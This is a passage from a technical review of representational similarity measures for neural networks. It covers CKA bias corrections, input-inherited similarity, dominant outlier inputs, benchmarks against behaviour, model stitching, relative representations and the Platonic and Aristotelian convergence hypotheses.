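2. In the second network, a share p of the units also follow f. The rest follow another curve, g, which has the same variance as f and is uncorrelated with it.
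3. The true CKA is then p/√[p² + (1 − p)²].
4. A researcher records N units of the second network. All that the recording reveals about p is how many of those units follow f.
5. The average result of any estimator is therefore a weighted sum of the probabilities of recording 0, 1, 2, … N such units. Each probability is a polynomial in p, so the average is one too.
6. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no estimator can match it on average across any range of values of p.

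For example, if the researcher records only one unit, the average of any estimator changes linearly as p goes from 0 to 1, but the true CKA follows a curve.

The squared Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) avoids the division. If K and L are the centred Gram matrices, each scaled by the number of units and inputs, it is

CKD² = ΣKᵢⱼ² + ΣLᵢⱼ² − 2ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ.

In the family above, this equals 2(1 − p)², which is a polynomial. More generally, each of the three terms has an unbiased estimator, so their sum does too. Xiong and colleagues used Song's correction for the term that compares the two networks and Chun's for the terms that compare each network with itself.

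They also bounded how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. With M inputs and N₁ and N₂ units, the variance is at most a constant times (CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂. This rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space. Learning how a single neuron responds to all natural images would take an impractical number of images because they vary in so many ways, but comparing two populations doesn't require that many.

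The bound also suggests whether adding inputs or units would help more. With 1,000 inputs and 100 units from each network, ε is 0.021. Using ten times as many inputs lowers it only to 0.0201, whereas using ten times as many units lowers it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and units about equal, unless one is much easier to increase. Tests on image classifiers and on recordings from three visual areas in two monkeys followed the predicted pattern.

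The drawback of CKD is that it depends on the overall size of the activations. If we double every activation in network X, each entry of its Gram matrix is multiplied by four. By CKD, X is then about seven times as far from its own enlarged copy as it is from Z. This makes CKD awkward for comparing language models, whose activations differ greatly in size. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and present CKD as easier to estimate, without claiming that it is better in general.

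The remedies correct for different things:

| Remedy | Too few inputs | Unrecorded units | Best of many layers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the whole analysis | yes | no | yes | measures excess over chance, not the true score |
| Debiased CKA | yes | no | no | too low when units are missing |
| Chun and colleagues' estimator | yes | yes | no | can vary widely when similarity is low |
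| Squared CKD | yes | yes | no | depends on the size of the activations |

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

These remedies don't address another problem, which remains even with unlimited inputs and units. Two networks can represent the same inputs as similar because both preserve relations already present in the data. For example, two photographs with nearly the same pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network.

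In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two effectively random networks by adding a lot of noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original classifier and a version trained further on similar photographs scored only 0.95, although one would expect them to share more learned features than two random networks.

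To remove the inherited part, Cui and colleagues compute a Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs and subtract as much of it as possible from each network's Gram matrix K:

K − αK₀, where α = ΣKᵢⱼK₀ᵢⱼ / ΣK₀ᵢⱼ².

The result may no longer be a valid Gram matrix, so its negative eigenvalues are removed before CKA is computed. This adjustment lowered the random networks' score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, reversing their order.

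They then tested whether each measure could tell trained networks from random ones, which they made either by adding noise to the weights or by shuffling them. They compared a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They counted a pair as detected if it scored above nearly all pairs of random networks.

| Part of network | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Adjusted CKA, noise | Adjusted CKA, shuffled |
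|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Block 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Block 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Block 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Block 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Neither measure detected more than 2 per cent of the pairs in the last three blocks. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers differ because the two collections contain different kinds of object. Their method also assumes that the inputs' relations add to the learned ones, which is less plausible after many layers.

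The adjustment made a large difference with text. The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected the model to change more when a classifier could more easily distinguish the language from English. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to the original was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 after the adjustment.

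The score of 0.99 for random networks was accurate, because their first layers did arrange those photographs in nearly the same way. It misleads only if we take it as evidence of something the networks learned. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't expose the problem, because it also destroys the match that comes from the photographs themselves. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, but those inputs were random noise, which probably had little structure for the networks to preserve.

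Laakso and Cottrell's second colour experiment holds up well by this standard. For the real encoding, relations inherited from the inputs would alone give a correlation of only about 0.05 between two networks' distances. Removing the contribution of those relations barely lowers the high correlation they observed.

### Inputs with very large activations

A few inputs can also determine the score. Suppose two networks have two units each and receive the same 1,000 inputs. The first unit outputs 30 for the same eight inputs in both networks and 0 for the rest. The second unit outputs 1 or −1 for every input, in patterns unrelated between the networks. Linear CKA is 0.98. If we leave out the eight inputs, the first unit never varies, and CKA falls to 0.

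The correlation of distances is almost as vulnerable, at 0.93 with the eight inputs included. A rank correlation would be only about 0.06, because it depends on the distances to those inputs being the longest, but not on how much longer they are.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found something similar in trained image classifiers. Earlier work had used CKA to compare every layer of a network with every other. In networks that were large relative to their training data, long runs of consecutive layers all scored very high with one another, a pattern called block structure. This suggested that many of the layers might be redundant. But the same layers had little in common with the layers of a copy of the network trained from different starting weights.

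Both observations had the same cause. Within a block, one direction accounted for most of the variation in the activations, so CKA mostly measured whether two layers shared that direction. A small group of images produced activations along it that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another copy. CKA was high between layers of the same network because they responded strongly to the same images, and low between the two copies because they responded strongly to different images.

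When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10 per cent of images with the largest values along the main direction, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one network, leaving out 1 per cent was enough. Other kernels were also sensitive to these images, but linear CKA produced the most pronounced blocks.

The strong responses were real features of the networks. Plain images in the preferred background colour produced even larger activations than the photographs. But the networks didn't need the dominant direction to classify well. When training penalised a layer for having more than 20 per cent of its variance in one direction, the blocks disappeared, accuracy didn't fall, and separately trained copies became more similar.

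### Differences that come from the training data

So far, "sample" has meant the inputs that researchers use for the comparison. The examples that a network learned from are another sample, and they can change its representation. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analysed pairs of simple linear networks that learned the same rule from separate sets of noisy examples. When signal and noise are equally strong, their formula gives the following correlations between what the two networks learn:

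| Training examples per input dimension | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 |

Agreement between networks nearly vanishes when each has just enough freedom to fit every example, noise included, because each then fits its own noise. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in nonlinear networks and on real data. A low score of this kind reflects a real difference between the networks, so a good correction should preserve it.

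### Checks before trusting a score

Several checks follow, most of which take only a few extra lines of code:

- **Estimate the baseline first.** With 50 effective dimensions in each layer, ordinary CKA needs about 1,000 inputs to bring its baseline down to 0.05. Debiased CKA is the safer default, especially for comparing layers of different widths.
- **Shuffle everything that led to the reported number.** If the analysis chose the best layer, the best prompt or the best kernel, every shuffle should make the same choice again. Inputs that belong together should stay together.
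- **Ask whether the units are a sample.** For a complete layer of an artificial network, they usually aren't. For brain recordings, or a random subset of a very wide layer, Chun and colleagues' estimator or CKD is more suitable, and more units may help more than more inputs.
- **Score the raw inputs and some untrained networks.** If two trained networks agree no more than two untrained ones of the same design, their agreement is not evidence of learning.
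- **Sort the inputs by the length of their activation vectors.** Recomputing the score without the top 1 per cent and the top 10 per cent shows whether a few inputs produced it.
- **Repeat the comparison on different inputs.** When Nguyen and colleagues ran classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 on medical images instead, the pattern of similarity between layers changed markedly, although the networks were the same.

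## Does a high score mean that two networks work or behave alike?

A score that passes these checks describes how similarly two layers arrange the inputs tested. Researchers often also want to know whether the networks give the same answers, or reach them in the same way. Functional similarity is the usual term for similarity in what networks output or do.

Representational and functional similarity constrain each other only loosely. If one network labels a photograph "cat" and another labels it "dog", the networks must differ somewhere, but not necessarily in the layer being compared. If they share every weight up to and including the last hidden layer and differ only in the final layer, that hidden layer gets a perfect score on any measure, however often the networks disagree.

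Two networks can also give matching answers without having matching representations. One network might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. Both would give the same answers for photographs of cows in fields and horses in stables. They may even score highly on a relational measure, because both group the cows together and keep them apart from the horses. But their answers would differ for a photograph of a cow on a beach, where there is no grass for the second network to detect.

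Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, mention other researchers' finding that when networks learned several tasks in turn, CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

### Different geometry, same answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, looked for changes that lower CKA sharply without affecting a network's answers. Their main example shifts some of the points in activation space, all by the same amount and in the same direction, and leaves the rest where they are. In the following illustration, a layer has two units, and the network answers "yes" whenever the first is positive:

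| Input | Answer | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | (1, 3) | (1, 23) |
| 2 | yes | (1, −3) | (1, 17) |
| 3 | no | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| 4 | no | (−1, −3) | (−1, −3) |

The shift adds 20 to the second unit for inputs 1 and 2. None of the answers change, because they depend only on the first unit. But linear CKA between the two versions of the layer is 0.18, and the correlation of distances is −0.39.

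Davari and colleagues worked out what happens as the shift grows without limit. Let p be the share of points that stay put, and m the distance between their average and the average of all the original points. Let v be the average squared distance of the original points from that overall average, and D their effective number of dimensions. CKA then approaches

p/(1 − p) × m²/v × √D.

In the example, this is 1 × 1/10 × √1.22 = 0.11. The shifted layer varies almost entirely along the direction that separates the moved points from the others, so the score depends on how much of the original variation lay between those two groups.

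The researchers tried the same thing on a real image classifier, using its last hidden layer's responses to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A linear classifier could sort these responses into the correct classes about 91 per cent of the time. Treating each photograph's responses as a point, the researchers moved the points for one class without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered responses fell almost to zero, although a single linear classifier was still more than 90 per cent accurate on both. Moving one photograph's point could also lower the score drastically, but only if it moved a long way.

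Training can also change CKA scores in almost any way. Davari and colleagues took a classifier with 85.9 per cent accuracy and trained it further to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen grid of CKA scores between its layers. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent after they raised the scores for every pair of layers, and 85.4 per cent after they lowered them all. They also produced grids that resembled a Christmas tree and a goblin. In the network with raised scores, part of one class had moved far from everything else. This resembles the shift in the theorem, although neither training goal called for it.

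These were deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues accept that many applications may never encounter them. They may also be harder to carry out on large models. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to lower its CKA with the original, the model lost its ability to use language. But a milder version of the problem arises naturally in the image classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues studied, where a few photographs with plain backgrounds dominated the score. In all these cases CKA correctly reflects a difference in geometry, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the behaviour differs too.

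### Same geometry, different features

Two systems can get a high score without sharing a mechanism. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). One system represents only how objects reflect light, and another represents only their shape. If the test objects are glossy balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both systems will represent the balloons as similar to the light bulbs and different from the dogs. RSA gives the systems a high score because the glossy objects in this set are also the round ones.

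To create such a case in trained networks, the researchers used copies of VGG-16, an image classifier, and the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

1. They trained one copy on ordinary photographs and measured how far apart it represented the ten classes.
2. They chose ten pixel positions, one per class, so that the distances between positions correlated with the distances between classes.
3. They altered a single pixel in every training photograph, at the position for its class, and trained another copy on the altered photographs.
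4. They compared the two copies with RSA, using test photographs with and without the altered pixel.

The copy trained on altered photographs classified photographs perfectly with the telltale pixel but performed near chance without it, because it had learned to find the pixel and almost nothing about animals or vehicles. The ordinary copy was equally accurate with and without the pixel. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the two copies scored about as highly as two ordinary networks do. The score was low on photographs without the pixel. It was also much lower when the researchers chose pixel positions unrelated to the distances between classes.

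The method also worked with brain recordings. A network that relied entirely on a small added patch matched responses in macaque inferior temporal cortex as closely as a network trained on natural photographs did.

In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues addressed the possible objection that pixels would never line up with a network's geometry by accident. They ignored the measured distances and placed pixels using only the category tree of the photographs with which Kriegeskorte and colleagues had found a match between monkeys and humans. In one arrangement, pixels for inanimate objects went near the top of the picture and those for animate ones near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right. A network trained on pixels placed this way matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. The match was significantly weaker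 when the pixels were placed randomly.

Natural features could easily follow the same tree. Cats and dogs are more alike in colour, texture and outline than either is to a ship, so a system that uses only texture may arrange them much as a system that uses only outline does. This makes the problem of shared labels harder to avoid. Townsend could remove the contrast between same-category and different-category pairs by comparing category averages, but here the averages agree even though the two systems use different features.

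Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that a confound of this kind explains any published score. A researcher who suspects one can change the test photographs so that the feature is no longer correlated with the category, then check whether the score stays high. This is easy when the feature is a pixel the researcher added, but harder with natural photographs, because nobody has a complete list of the features that occur together in them.

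### Testing the measures against behaviour

Constructed cases show how the measures can fail, while benchmarks give some idea of how well they do on ordinary models. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) borrowed two requirements from statistics. A measure should be sensitive, meaning it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning it does not respond to other changes.

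They first checked specificity on pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model. CKA did better, with higher similarity between the two seventh layers than between layers 7 and 4, or layers 7 and 10, of the same model.

To check sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the components that remained. They counted the deletion as detectable once the altered layer was farther from the original than the same layer of a separately trained model was.

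| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Accuracy at that point (80% before deletion) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the layer had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance by the time CKA detected the damage. This happened because CKA weights high-variance directions heavily.

The full benchmark has 30,480 examples. In each set of models, Ding and colleagues used the most accurate one as the reference. For every other model, they recorded its accuracy gap and representational distance from the reference. They computed the rank correlation between these gaps and distances. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the sets.

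| What varies between models | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed and layer | film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random seed and deleted components | film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
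| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Random seed, image classifiers | corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computable |

All three measures track accuracy well when the models differ greatly in what they can do, as early and late layers do. The result for misleading word overlap is more surprising, because measures computed from activations on ordinary sentences gave some indication of how the models would behave on misleading ones. However, accuracy on the misleading sentences ranged from zero to nearly 60 per cent, and such wide variation makes a relation easier to detect. The relation is weak or absent in the last three rows. Procrustes was always close to the best measure in the first three rows, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a foundation for new measures.

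A gap in accuracy is a crude record of behaviour. Two classifiers can each be 90 per cent accurate without making a single mistake in common. *ReSi*, a larger benchmark, therefore also compares the models' individual outputs. It covers 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs, with six tests:

- **Accuracy:** whether representations differ more when accuracy differs more, among ten models trained with different random seeds.
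- **Outputs:** the same, but for differences in the probabilities that the models give to each class.
- **Random labels:** whether the measure separates models that learned the true labels from models that memorised random ones.
- **Shortcuts:** whether it separates models by how reliably an added feature gave away the label during training.
- **Augmentation:** whether it separates models by how heavily the researchers had altered their training inputs.
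- **Layers:** whether similarity falls as two layers of one model get farther apart.

The next table gives results for BERT on film reviews, then for the image classifier ResNet18. The accuracy, output and layer tests use rank correlations. The other three use a separation score, which is 1 when every pair from the same group scores above every mixed pair. Neighbour overlap here is the number of nearest neighbours an input has in both representations, divided by the number it has in at least one.

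| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06, 0.36 | −0.23, 0.06 | −0.14, 0.21 | 0.17, −0.11 |
| Outputs | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.44, 0.12 | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.54, 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.48, 0.75 | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.35, 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.47, 1.00 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.64, 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.61, 0.98 | 0.52, 0.71 | 0.39, 0.79 |
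| Layers | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.55 | 0.96, 0.55 |

No measure was best overall. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap did best on images. Procrustes gave substantially different results depending on whether the researchers first scaled each representation to a standard size.

The perfect shortcut scores for ResNet18 seem to conflict with the pixel experiments, in which RSA failed to distinguish a network that relied on a shortcut from one that did not. The test inputs probably explain the difference. *ReSi* assigned shortcuts to its test photographs at random, so a network that relied on them would group the photographs differently from one that relied on their content. Dujmović and colleagues got their high RSA scores by keeping the pixel tied to the class. But breaking that tie helps only if the measure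 can detect the resulting difference, and on BERT none of these four measures separated the groups well.

*ReSi* is limited because it uses only the last hidden layer and could not fully control what the models learned. Two models from the same group may have solved the task in different ways, and the benchmark would then penalize a measure for correctly rating them as different.

### What a later layer could read out

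There is a mathematical reason to expect some connection between geometry and behaviour. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider a linear decoder, which multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the results. A later layer, or a downstream brain region, could extract information in roughly this way. Their argument, for two centred representations R and S with Gram matrices K and L, runs as follows:

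1. Define a task by giving each input a target value, and call the list of targets z.
2. For the first network, choose the decoder weights that make the output line up best with z, subject to a penalty on large weights. The best weights are proportional to Rᵀz, so a unit counts for more if its activation varies strongly with the target.
3. The decoder's output is therefore proportional to RRᵀz, which is Kz. The same steps give Lz for the second network.
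4. Measure how far the two decoders agree by the dot product of Kz and Lz.
5. Average this over random tasks in which the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. The average is ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the quantity that CKA starts from.

Dividing by the maximum, as before, gives linear CKA. A CKA score is therefore the average agreement between the two networks' best decoders, on a scale from 0 to 1.

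Other penalties lead to other measures. If the penalty applies to the size of the decoder's output instead of the size of its weights, the decoder can amplify a low-variance direction without an extra penalty. For layers of equal width, the resulting measure is the average squared correlation from CCA. The old dispute over whether a measure should ignore stretching then becomes a question of how much of a disadvantage large weights would be for the next layer.

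Networks X and Z of the three-input example show what the average contains. Consider three tasks, each of which picks out one input by giving it a target of 1 and the others 0:

| Input to pick out | Dot product of outputs (in 81sts) | Cosine between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| a | 717 | 0.62 |
| b | 6,342 | 0.96 |
| c | 6,342 | 0.96 |

The dot products add up to 13,401, the same total as in the earlier CKA calculation. The overall score of 0.91 combines close agreement about b and c with much weaker agreement about a, the input whose nearest neighbour differs between the networks.

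An average can also hide a task on which two networks have nothing in common. In the earlier pair of networks that answered "yes" according to their second units, CKA was 0.988, but a linear decoder trained to reproduce the first network's answers from the second network's activations would get no signal. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the tasks on which two networks agree most and least, which could be reported with the average. They also proved that a close Procrustes fit guarantees close agreement between decoders on average, but the reverse need not hold, especially if the two Gram matrices differ along many dimensions.

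Random tasks are an unrealistic basis for comparison because real tasks usually assign similar answers to similar inputs. The same mathematics applies to a more realistic set of tasks or to a single task of interest.

A more serious limit, which Roskies saw in RSA, is that a network may never use the information a decoder can read out. A high score could therefore reflect a lot of information that neither network uses. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that decoding may be an imperfect proxy for function. They also cite a case in which recurrent networks, which feed activations back into themselves, solved a task with similar dynamics but different geometry.

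### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's representations. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015. A researcher takes the early layers of network A and the later layers of network B, freezes both, and trains a simple layer to connect them. The stitching penalty is the rise in error compared with B on its own.

According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), the connecting layer has to be flexible enough to translate between the networks without adding to what their combined parts could compute. Otherwise, it might learn the task itself. A useful control is to stitch an untrained network to a trained one. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak did this in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) and found a high penalty, particularly in later layers.

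Stitching worked far better with trained networks. For image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, the penalty was at most 3 percentage points, while CKA varied, falling as low as 0. Bansal and colleagues also stitched networks trained on human labels to self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled photographs. The penalty was at most 5 points, and CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

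Features that the task does not need may explain some of this disagreement. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and we add 1,000 units of random noise with the same variance. CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 0.30, even with unlimited inputs. A stitching layer can ignore the noise by giving it a weight of zero. Stitching also has a direction, which CKA lacks. Bansal and colleagues improved a weaker network by replacing its early layers with those of a network trained on more data, whereas a CKA score for the same pair would show only that they differ.

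Csiszárik and colleagues showed that CKA and stitching can give conflicting results for a single network. They stitched a trained classifier to itself through a layer that at first changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. Accuracy stayed essentially the same, but CKA fell below 0.7, lower than the 0.92 average for their ordinary stitches between separately trained networks of this general type.

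However, stitching can overstate similarity. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues connected small image classifiers and found that the combined network could be highly accurate even when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of the other. They suspect that the connecting layer produces activations that differ from those the receiving network normally gets but still yield the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also concludes that a purely functional notion of similarity has significant drawbacks.

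An experiment by Csiszárik and colleagues fits this suspicion. They compared connecting layers trained on the task with connecting layers fitted only to match B's activations. The fitted layers worked fairly well in many places but failed badly at several depths where the task-trained ones succeeded. Evidently, the activations closest to B's were not always the most useful to B's later layers.

A perfect stitch shows that network A's layer contains the information network B needs, in a form that a simple layer can translate. It doesn't show how A works, because A's own later layers might rely on something else.

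### Using similarities as coordinates

Ordinary stitching requires a new connecting layer for each pair of networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid this by using relations as coordinates. They choose a set of inputs as anchors and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor. For example, an input with activations (3, 4) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a second network whose space is the same but rotated by a quarter turn and doubled in size, the input is at (−8, 6) and the anchors are at (0, 2) and (−2, 0), but the similarities are still 0.6 and 0.8.

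One test of the idea used FastText and Word2Vec, two collections of English word vectors trained on different data. The anchors were 300 words chosen at random from about 20,000 found in both. The two original vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, compared with 0.86 for the relative versions.

That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two lists of similarities to the same anchors could look alike even for unrelated words. A better test is whether a word's closest match in the other collection is the word itself. Moschella and colleagues divided 1 by the rank of the correct word and averaged the results, which gives 1 if the correct word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The scores were 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other.

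If a network's later layers are trained on relative representations instead of raw activations, they can accept input from a different network's early layers with no further training, as long as both networks use the same anchors. Moschella and colleagues joined parts of networks that had different random seeds or designs, and in one case combined early layers trained on ImageNet with later layers trained on CIFAR. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes joining networks across languages, where the anchors can be matched texts in the two languages instead of identical inputs.

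Relative representations can also track performance. Moschella and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks to classify items in Cora, a standard graph dataset, and compared each with one accurate reference network. The more accurate networks tended to be more similar to the reference. Among networks that reached 50 per cent accuracy, similarity and accuracy had an average correlation of 0.955 over the course of training. The networks ranged widely in quality, as in the easier tests by Ding and colleagues, so the result does not show that similarity could distinguish two good networks that make different mistakes.

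Joining parts without training is a harder test than ordinary stitching, because no connecting layer can learn to produce activations that happen to work. It succeeds only if the two networks place inputs at nearly the same angles to the anchors. Cosine similarity also discards the length of each activation vector, so later layers can't use any information stored there.

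## Are large networks converging on the same relational structure?

Laakso and Cottrell's small colour networks developed similar representations after learning the same task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued far more broadly that modern networks converge on one representation as they grow larger and learn more tasks, even when some learn only from images and others only from text. Several groups have since tested this claim on much the same models and reached different conclusions, largely because they used different relational measures.

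### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues compare images and sentences to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. Images and sentences both come from the same world, so networks that model either one well enough should arrive at the same statistical model of that world.

A representation can be characterised by its Gram matrix, or kernel. Convergence then means that different networks' kernels become more alike, whether or not their individual units respond similarly.

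Their first test compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the models by how many of 19 other classification tasks each could solve, counting a task as solved if the model got at least 80 per cent of the best score. Models that solved many tasks had more similar representations than models that solved few.

In the second test, vision models received images from Wikipedia and language models received the images' captions. Each row of a vision model's matrix was its response to one image, and the same row of a language model's matrix was its response to that image's caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the images. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with captions, matched them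 best.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured agreement by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, we list its k nearest neighbours in each network, count how many appear in both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all inputs. (Elsewhere, as in the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), "mutual nearest neighbours" means a pair of samples that are each among the other's nearest.)

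Suppose a vision network places five images along a line, a language model does the same with their captions, and k is 2:

| Pair | Image position | Caption position | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | b, c | b, d | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | a, c | a, d | 1 |
| c | 3 | 9 | a, b | d, e | 0 |
| d | 7 | 5 | c, e | b, c | 1 |
| e | 12 | 10 | c, d | c, d | 2 |

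The networks share 5 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.5. This equals the null baseline, k/(n − 1) = 2/4, which is the chance that a neighbour in one list also appears in the other when the networks are unrelated.

The highest score in the image and caption experiment, which used 1,024 inputs and k = 10, was 0.16. An image and its caption therefore shared 1.6 of their 10 nearest neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues did not settle whether this score reflected strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

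They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They thought CKA was too strict because it also depends on exactly how a network relates unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The trend became clearer when they restricted a version of CKA to fewer and fewer neighbours. The original evidence was therefore about which inputs are close together, although the hypothesis was about the whole kernel.

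### The Aristotelian hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (ICML 2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić repeated the experiment with 1,024 images and captions, using all 204 pairs of 12 language models and 17 vision models. As in the original study, they took the highest score over all combinations of layers, but they then calibrated it against shuffled pairings. The table shows how strongly each measure's scores correlated with the language models' capability.

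| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.45 is still appreciable, but calibrated CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Neighbour overlap still rose with model size. It also rose with language-model size when large video models replaced the image models, but not when small video models did.

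Gröger and colleagues then checked whether the models agreed on distances between neighbours. They used CKA with a small-bandwidth Gaussian kernel, which depends mainly on the distances between close inputs. After calibration, they found no alignment on this measure, although the models did agree on which inputs were neighbours.

They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*. The hypothesis is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships, which they say "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic version. Two networks with the same full geometry must have the same neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. The reverse doesn't hold, because squaring every distance in a network, for instance, would change the distances but keep each input's neighbours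 the same.

### Is the difference about scale or distance?

CKA covers all pairs of inputs and uses the distances between them, while neighbour overlap covers only close pairs and ignores how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses a measure that covers the whole arrangement of inputs but ignores distances, to separate these two differences.

The measure uses each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. In the five-pair example, the images' tree has the links ab, bc, cd and de, and the captions' tree has ab, bd, cd and ce. The trees share two of four links, so the overlap is 0.5.

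On the same 204 model pairs, tree overlap remained above chance after calibration and generally rose with model size. Junwon You and colleagues, who devised the test, then reduced the weight of each shared link or neighbour according to how much its relative length differed between the networks. With a moderate penalty, under which a 10 per cent difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, average scores fell to 39 per cent (neighbours) and 35 per cent (trees) of their original values. Stricter penalties also flattened the trend with model size. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

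The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree always links every input to its nearest neighbour. If such a link were missing, adding it and removing a longer one would shorten the tree. In their tests of vision and language models, about 88 per cent of the shared tree links were these nearest-neighbour links. There were usually more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but they had no established trend with model size.

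Shi and colleagues also tested whether vision and language models put all distances in the same order but stretch long and short ones differently. This would reconcile the results, because it would lower CKA but leave every neighbour in place. For each of 136 model pairs, they fitted a curve that could stretch distances in any way that kept their order, and it explained almost none of the disagreement left by a straight line. The models apparently order many distances differently too.

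### Calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues also questioned whether global convergence had really disappeared. CKA's null baseline varies from layer to layer because it depends on a layer's effective number of dimensions. When researchers shuffle the inputs and take the highest score over all layers, that score usually comes from the layers with the highest baselines, which may not be the layers that match best in the real data.

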